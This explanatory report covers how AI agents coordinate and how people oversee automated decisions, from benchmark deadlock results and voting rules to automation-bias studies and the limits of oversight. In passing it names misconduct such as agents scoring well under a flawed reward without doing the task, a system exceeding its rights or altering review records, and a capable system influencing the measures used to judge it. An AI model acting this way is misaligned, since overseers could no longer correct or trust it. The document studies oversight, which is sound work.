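*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models get stuck in the same way. Five copies of one model played the philosophers for up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent could pick up either fork, release what it held or wait. The table shows how often runs ended in deadlock when the agents could not send messages. Each figure is based on 20 or 30 runs.

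| Model | All act at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, four of the five models did clearly worse than random moves. GPT-5.2's result was too close to random to distinguish with so few runs. Taking turns solved the problem for most models because the order of play put the agents in different situations. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed, mostly because its agents waited too much and ran out of time.

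Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept the model that failed most, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changed the rules around it:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step, all five agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait a random number of turns | 0% | 0.28 |
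| Instruction that even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages probably failed because the agents announced their plans simultaneously and could not adjust them. Three rounds let them revise, but took four to five times as many calls to the model. Even then, the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time. The fixed order required no extra calls and produced the most meals. Doubling the group to ten agents also cut deadlocks to 10%, since all ten are less likely to be holding one fork each.

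Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules, not the model's capability, determine whether agents coordinate. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash support the claim that rules matter, though no deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. Dismissing capability goes too far, because deadlock rates for different models under identical rules ranged from 25% to 90%. The benchmark also counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even if an agent would have released its fork at the next step.

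Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) describe a second test in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. They ran 630 trials with other models, and the agents took turns in random order. With five agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17%, but its agents never ate.

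Mistral's average score was nevertheless 0.83, well above GPT-5.4's 0.45. The scoring formula gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, so agents could score well without eating. Training another model, Qwen3-14B, on this score did not help either. It deadlocked in 87% of runs before training and 90% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An office that rewarded its agents for avoiding standoffs could similarly end up with agents that avoid them but never finish a file.

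### When two servers lose contact

Suppose two servers handle the grant office's payments. One does the work while the other stands by, and they exchange a signal every second. If the signal stops, the standby server cannot determine whether the active server has failed or only the link between them.

If each server's rule is to take charge when the other's signal stops, a broken link leaves both in charge, and families may get their grants twice. Engineers call this a "split brain". If the rule is to stop when the signal stops, nobody gets paid twice, but a broken link or the failure of either server halts all payments, which makes the pair less reliable than one server alone.

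The usual remedy is a third voter, often called a witness. It can be a small computer that stores no payment records and only votes on which server is in charge. A server may make payments only while it has two of the three votes, counting its own. If the link between the servers breaks, the witness votes for one of them and the other stops making payments. If the witness fails, the two servers still have a majority. The witness needs its own connection to each server, because a fault that cuts the link could otherwise cut off the witness too.

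| Voters | Votes needed | Voters that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

A cluster with four voters can survive no more failures than a cluster with three, because the fourth voter also raises the number of votes needed. This assumes that a faulty voter goes silent. If one voter instead sends different messages to different members, reaching agreement generally takes at least four voters, including the faulty one.

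### Driverless cars at an all-way stop

At an American all-way stop, every car must stop, and the first to arrive usually goes first. If two arrive together, the driver on the left gives way to the one on the right. If four arrive together, each has another car on its right, so all four must wait, as in the dining philosophers problem. Human drivers break the deadlock by waving or edging forward. Four copies of one cautious driving program might all wait, or all edge forward and brake together.

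The New York Times reported in 2015 that a Google driverless car got stuck at a four-way stop during a 2009 test. The car waited for the other cars to stop completely, but their human drivers kept creeping forward. Only the Google car was stuck, so this was not a standoff between equals.

In 2024, Waymo's cars honked at one another at night in a San Francisco car park. The company had programmed them to honk at vehicles that reversed too close, and the car park was full of its own cars manoeuvring. The cars were not deadlocked, but a sensible response to one careless driver became a nuisance when every car responded the same way. Waymo changed the software.

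Waymo did not report any standoffs between its cars during the San Francisco power cut. A company could prevent a standoff within its own fleet by giving priority to the car with the lowest number. Cars from different companies would need a common rule, or could each wait a short random time before moving.

### Comparing groups of agents on real tasks

Automated agents working together have more to coordinate than the dining philosophers, who only share forks. They must divide up a job, share what they find and recognise when they have finished. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of agent groups running on seven software frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

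Some of these failures resemble a livelock, such as when agents repeat completed steps or carry on because they do not recognise that the task is finished. Cemri and colleagues credit a 9.4% rise in one software-writing system's success rate to giving one agent the final say and describing the agents' roles more clearly, so the gain does not show what a final say achieves by itself.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared ways of organising agents more directly. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every design the same tools and a similar computing budget. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs at the end. Peer-to-peer agents debated until they reached a consensus. In the central design, one agent assigned the work and combined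 the results. The table shows each design's average performance compared with a single agent's.

| Task | Independent | Peer-to-peer | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −42% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Planning in Minecraft is a sequence of dependent steps, and the groups wasted effort splitting up work that a single agent could do in three moves. Every group design also did worse than a single agent at fixing software. On a set of command-line tasks, independent agents did 2% better than one agent, while centrally coordinated agents did 19% worse.

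Equal agents that talked to each other therefore did better than centrally coordinated ones on three of the four tasks in the table. The independent design did badly on most tasks, but it included no vote or comparison of the agents' answers, so its results are not evidence against majority voting.

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. According to the full paper, these often-repeated figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, though they are easy to misread as increases in failed tasks. The groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

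### Unanimity and averaging among six modules

Giving every agent a veto is another way to treat them equally. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) compared this with averaging their scores. Six modules, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, judged six proposed methods for keeping computers in agreement when some of them misbehave. Each module applied its own criterion, such as rigorous proofs, low cost or simplicity.

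| Rule | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| Any module may veto | 0 of 6 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Compromise rule designed by the modules | 2 of 6 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 of 6 |

All six proposals met the basic requirements, yet at least one module objected to each. A module that prioritizes cost and one that prioritizes complete proofs can easily block each other's preferred proposals. Even without such conflicts, unanimity quickly becomes harder to reach as modules are added. If each of six modules independently approves 80% of proposals, all six will agree to approve only 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

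Averaging, by contrast, lets five high scores outweigh a serious objection from the sixth module. The researchers call their average "weighted", but it counted every module equally. The compromise rule discarded proposals that scored far below the best alternative on any module's criteria, then lowered the required support over several rounds. It counted only objections that identified a specific technical problem.

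This was a feasibility study with six modules, six proposals and one run of each rule. The researchers make no statistical claims, and they counted acceptances without measuring the quality of the accepted proposals. The study shows that giving every module a veto can block every proposal, but it cannot show which of the other rules led to the best decisions.

### Why copies that agree prove little

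A group of agents can reach a decision and still share an error. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so they tend to misread the same form in the same way. Asking a model several times removes some of the random variation in its answers, but not the mistakes it makes consistently.

Different models share many errors too. In the two studies of people and models described earlier, the correlations between models' errors ranged from 0.60 to 0.84. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

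Suppose the grant office replaces its scoring system with three systems that decide by majority vote, each wrong on 200 of the 1,000 applications. Assume that the three give the same verdict for a common reason on 60% of applications and err independently on the rest, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

| Correlation between errors | Errors by majority vote | Unanimous verdicts | Errors among unanimous verdicts |
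|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 520 | 8 (1.5%) |
| 0.6 | 162 | 808 | 123 (15%) |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

As the correlation between their errors rises, the three systems agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Even with fully independent errors, they make slightly more than the 100 errors the official makes alone.

Letting the agents talk can make shared error worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which pressure to agree during a debate suppressed correct minority views. But several rounds of messages freed the agents at the dining table from deadlock. The office should therefore record each agent's verdict first, as it should with the official, and then let the agents discuss only who handles which file.

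### The case for equal agents

Equal agents have an advantage over a central coordinator, whose failure can stop the whole group. If one coordinator works 99% of the time, it is down for about 88 hours a year. If three equal servers each work 99% of the time, fail independently, and any two can keep the group running, the group is down for less than three hours a year. A software bug that crashes all three at once, or a power cut in their building, would remove most of this benefit.

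Equal agents can also catch each other's mistakes if they are different enough. An office could use models from different companies, give them different evidence, or combine a language model with a fixed formula. It then has to measure whether their errors differ, since models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Different agents may also be harder to coordinate, because they may interpret the same message or instruction differently.

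### Ways to break a standoff

| Fix | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Every agent takes shared items in the same numbered order | Somebody has to number everything in advance |
| Random delay | Agents that collide wait different lengths of time before trying again | Wastes time, and a collision can recur |
| Odd number of voters | A yes-or-no vote cannot tie if everyone votes | An absence can make the number even |
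| Rotating leader | One agent decides for a limited time, then another takes over | The group must agree on who leads |
| Time limit | An agent that waits too long gives up what it holds | Can turn a deadlock into a livelock |
| Referral to a person | Someone settles the cases that remain | Cases can pile up |

Ordering prevents deadlock because agents can't end up waiting for each other in a circle. Suppose the forks are numbered and every philosopher must pick up the lower-numbered one first. A philosopher who holds one fork and waits for another is then waiting for a higher number. In a circle of waiting philosophers, the numbers would have to keep rising and yet return to where they started. In the grant office, it would be enough for every agent to lock the household's file before the budget.

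The fixes work best in combination. Raft, a widely used method for keeping servers in agreement, combines four. The leader regularly sends a signal to the other servers. A server that receives no signal for a randomly chosen time, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds, requests votes from the others to become leader. Each server votes once per election, and a candidate needs a majority of all the servers, including any that are down. Because the waiting times differ, one server usually requests votes first and wins before another becomes a candidate. If the votes split, the servers wait new random times and try again. A former leader cut off from most of the servers by a broken link cannot get a majority, so it cannot make decisions that conflict with the new leader's.

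Agents should refer a conflict to a person only after these automatic fixes have failed and they have reached a set limit on retries. If two agents in the grant office still request the same budget after three attempts, the official could decide which application goes first. But referral happens only when the agents get stuck, so with a correlation of 0.6 it would miss the 123 applications on which all three systems agree on the wrong verdict. The office therefore also needs a person to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

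## Testing whether the person's share is real

An official who checks a sample of the machines' unanimous verdicts helps only if she notices the wrong ones. Likewise, giving a person the final say helps only if that person notices the system's mistakes. People often rely too much on automated systems, a tendency known as automation bias. They may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

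### How a final say becomes the machine's decision

Suppose the scoring system proposes and the official decides. If she judged every file independently, she would disagree with the system on 260 of the 1,000 applications, or 26%, and make 100 errors. Now suppose she is busy and accepts the system's verdict in a random 80% of those disagreements. She then overrides the system on only 52 applications, or 5.2%. This avoids 64 of her mistakes but loses 144 of her correct verdicts, so total errors rise from 100 to 180. The system alone would make 200 errors, so her review now removes only 20, even though she still signs every decision.

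The low override rate does not prove that anything is wrong. In another office, the system might be wrong on only 50 of 1,000 files, and the official might have learned that it is usually right. If she also overrides it 52 times and corrects 45 of its errors, only 12 errors remain. The two officials have the same override rate, but one does excellent work and the other adds very little. What separates them is the balance of good and bad overrides:

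remaining errors = system's errors − good overrides + bad overrides

This is 200 − 36 + 16 = 180 for the busy official and 50 − 45 + 7 = 12 for the other.

A high rate is ambiguous too, because people may be ignoring the system. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court staff in one US state. Judges called a risk assessment tool "useless" and "a waste of time", and some people did not know that their courtrooms were supposed to use it.

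### Six tests for the grant office

The office can run these tests in order. The numbers are based on the error rates above and give roughly an 80% chance or better of detecting a problem of the size described.

| Test | Result that signals trouble | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Record the official's verdict before showing the system's | She gives way as often when the system is wrong as when it is right | 200 files, with about 52 disagreements |
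| Plant known errors | She catches 70% or fewer, although she would catch 90% unaided | 30 planted errors |
| Compare outcomes of overridden and accepted files | Half or fewer of her overrides are right, or many accepted verdicts are wrong | 50 overrides and 100 accepted files |
| Measure time per case | Many files take less time than reading them would, or disputed files take no longer than others | 65 disputed and 65 undisputed files |
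| Vary the default | Approvals shift by 10 percentage points with the option the screen preselects | 390 files for each version |
| Check for penalties | Mistaken overrides get people into trouble far more often than mistaken acceptances | The office's rules, and 20 mistakes of each kind |

Unless the office records the official's verdict before she sees the score, it can't tell which of her own judgments she gave up. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a measure of automation bias that counts correct human judgments replaced by wrong machine output. The busy official's count would be 144. Recording the verdict first can also change the behaviour being measured, since research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance. The office should therefore keep showing the score immediately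 on a random share of files, and compare how often she overrides it on those files and on the rest.

The office can plant errors to test whether an official would catch a mistake. Unaided, she would catch 180 of the system's 200 errors, but when busy she catches only 36. At those rates, she would catch about 27 of 30 planted errors unaided and about 5 when busy. To plant an error, the office can take a closed file with a known outcome, attach a wrong recommendation and make sure that no letter goes out. It should tell officials that it plants errors, but not in which files.

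Some experiments have found that wrong automated advice strongly affects people's judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The effect can also be much smaller. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public identified aircraft with a decision aid, and both groups followed wrong advice less than 10% of the time.

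Comparing outcomes requires checking both the files where the official overrides the system and those where she accepts its verdict. The busy official's overrides look good because 69% of them are right, while someone who overrode at random would be right only as often as the system is wrong, or 20% of the time. But about 17 in 100 of the verdicts she accepts are wrong, compared with 3 in 100 if she judged independently. An office that audited only her overrides would miss this. The office also has to inspect a random sample of refused homes, or it will never learn whether those families deserved a grant. She overrides so rarely that it takes almost 1,000 files to produce 50 overrides.

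Time per case is easy to measure but harder to interpret. If the official has 30 hours for 400 files, she has four and a half minutes for each. A decision after ten seconds suggests she did not read the form, while one after twenty minutes may mean she was on the phone. A log of which documents she opened helps show whether she reviewed the file. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). However, *Stuck on Suggestions* reports conflicting findings on whether time pressure increases automation bias.

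The office can vary the default by preselecting "grant" on some files, "refuse" on others and nothing on the rest, choosing at random. It can also show the score with or without a recommended verdict. A natural experiment in Kentucky suggests that a recommendation by itself affects decisions. Judges there already had risk scores for defendants when a policy of June 2011 began recommending against money bail for those at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendations alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose scores gave judges little new information.

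Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges, because part of the blame for a bad outcome then falls on whoever designed it. The same incentive could keep an official from overriding a system. If a mistaken override causes her five times as much trouble as a mistaken acceptance, she protects herself best by overriding only when she is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that the system is wrong. She would therefore accept a recommendation that she was 75% sure was wrong.

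Informal penalties can also discourage overriding. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A form that officials fill in only when they override could have the same effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm people's careers where an organisation measures throughput. Outside pressure can also affect how often people follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

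### What courts show about overrides

Green surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concluded that the evidence suggested people could not do the job these policies gave them. The policies remain popular, and Spatola writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that US policymakers still make a human in the loop their default safeguard. Court studies since Green's survey support part of his criticism, although blind obedience is not the usual problem they find.

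Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and judges overrode it in 18% of cases. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the more lenient judges' results. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for being more lenient.

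About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they could not have been identified by their override rates.

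The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that arrest gave them almost no information about the next defendant.

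A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a more favourable picture of human judgment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on cash bail. Judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and 25% when they had. Seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate. Always following the algorithm would have made the decisions worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

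The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin algorithm did worse partly because it was harsher than the judges, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in leniency before making their comparison. An office that wants to know whether its official adds anything should therefore compare her with the system twice, once using the system's actual pass mark and once using a pass mark that approves as many households as she does.

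People can also be good at noticing a machine's errors. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The fault acted as an accidental planted-error test, and the staff did fairly well on it.

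*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance. One study found that the tools' influence faded over time. Nearly all this evidence comes from American courts and fairly simple scoring formulas. Judges are also experienced, independent and used to disagreeing with advice, so an official who has to meet a weekly target may behave differently.

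### Tennis umpires under machine review

People may decide differently when a machine can overrule them, even before it intervenes. In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls. The Hawk-Eye camera system could then overturn a call, with the result shown on a screen in front of the crowd. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' first calls in 109 matches without this review and 589 with it. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in both groups, so the researchers could identify mistakes that nobody challenged.

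When their calls could be reviewed, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 percentage points less often for balls up to 20 mm inside it. This is likely because a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct. It has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Correcting a wrong "in" call usually just ends the point.

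Knowing that a machine would catch their mistakes did not seem to make officials careless. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance. Within a match, they also tended not to repeat the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed. However, tournaments did not adopt review at random, and among those observed both with and without it, the shift towards "in" calls was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

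A similar shift could happen at the grant office. Families paid by mistake rarely complain, so appeals would mostly expose wrongful refusals, and an official might start approving doubtful applications. Her total errors might stay at 100 while the office pays many more families who don't qualify. The office should therefore count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, both before and after it introduces appeals.

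### Which remedies help

Explaining the machine's advice is a popular remedy, but the results are mixed. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. For example, an official who reads "income is £400 above the limit, see payslip 3" can check one number, whereas "the overall profile suggests low need" gives her nothing to check and may only sound convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong medical recommendations.

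Language models may make the problem worse, because they can justify a wrong answer fluently. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a leading language model showed significant automation bias, deferring to it even when it was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, was more reassuring. Researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes who had received a chatbot's help, and did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it does not show how many of its mistakes they would have caught.

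Asking for the person's verdict before showing them the system's is still the best-supported remedy, and the cheapest. Feedback on past decisions, training that includes known errors, and enough time for each file are sensible additions, but the office should repeat the planted-error test afterwards to see whether they worked.

### When the system is far more capable than its reviewer

All these tests assume that somebody can recognise a right answer. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what happens when a system is so much more capable than people that nobody can. He considers a hypothetical superintelligent system with limited public authority, which people may suspend and must periodically reauthorise.

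Rost starts with central banks, which know more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee them. A bank may keep some of its reasoning private, but legislators can still question its leaders, see whether inflation is on target and replace the people in charge. Weakness in one check therefore need not weaken the others. Rost argues that an extreme gap in ability between overseers and an automated system makes all three checks fail together, because overseers who can't evaluate the system's work can't follow its reasons, judge its answers or know when to penalise it.

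The grant office's tests would have the same problem. The official's first verdicts would mostly reveal her own mistakes, testers could plant only errors they understood, and extra time would not help her follow reasoning she couldn't understand. Current systems can already be hard to supervise where they are weakest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence items, the kind that a joint system would send to people. Showing people the AI's two best answers improved their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller improvement could have been due to chance.

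People could judge the system by its track record, as patients do with surgeons whose techniques they don't understand. Rost considers this the most promising route, but objects that a very capable system could influence the measures by which people judge it, or change so many things that nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise. A track record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. After 1,000 decisions without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 decisions without a serious failure, assuming future cases resemble past ones.

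Limiting the system's scope reduces the damage a failure can do, and Rost thinks institutions could design such limits. They are hard to keep because each success is a reason to hand over another task, a crisis may push people to let the system act outside its scope, and few public problems have clear boundaries. Mandatory renewal helps because the system's authority lapses unless people renew it, but they still need some basis for deciding whether to do so.

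Several systems could also check one another. This would avoid a single point of failure, but people would still have to decide which system to believe when the systems disagreed.

Rost's result for the extreme case follows largely from how he defines it, since he tests a system that people cannot understand against theories that require them to understand it. He fairly defends the tests themselves by pointing out that they give varied results for existing institutions, so they do not condemn everything. In practice, it matters more how much of a system's work people can check without being able to do it themselves. A computer can verify each step of a formal proof that no person could have found, and anyone can see whether a repaired roof still leaks. People have no similar way to check a thirty-year plan to reduce poverty, so a system's skill at designing roof repairs is a poor reason to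 let it decide on that plan too.

### When to widen, narrow or withdraw a machine's rights

| Change | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Widen | On independently checked outcomes, the system makes fewer errors than the person on this kind of file, and no more of the most harmful kind. Someone can still reverse its decisions in time. |
| Narrow | Reviewers miss many planted errors even after the office has fixed workloads and penalties, errors rise among accepted files, or the supplier has changed the system since the last tests. |
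| Withdraw | Nobody can check the outcomes, nobody can stop serious harm in time, or the system has acted beyond its rights or altered the records needed to review it. |

Widening the system's decision rights needs more evidence than people might expect. In the earlier deferral example, the system made 20 errors on 600 ordinary applications, half as many as the official. The office would need about 670 checked files to have an 80% chance of confirming such a difference. If it does confirm one, it should widen the system's rights for ordinary files only.

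The office can narrow the system's role quickly and temporarily. After an update, it could go back to having the official decide every file without seeing the score until the new version has passed the tests. The office should not wait for statistics before withdrawing the system, because a single unauthorised payment run justifies stopping it while someone investigates.

The person who decides on these changes should not be the supplier or a manager whose bonus depends on faster processing. Each right should expire on a set date unless that person renews it after seeing new results. If the tests show that the official's overrides do more harm than good, the office could train her on the files she got wrong, or ask a colleague to confirm her overrides, before it considers giving the system more power. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement, the office may have to find a better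 reviewer.
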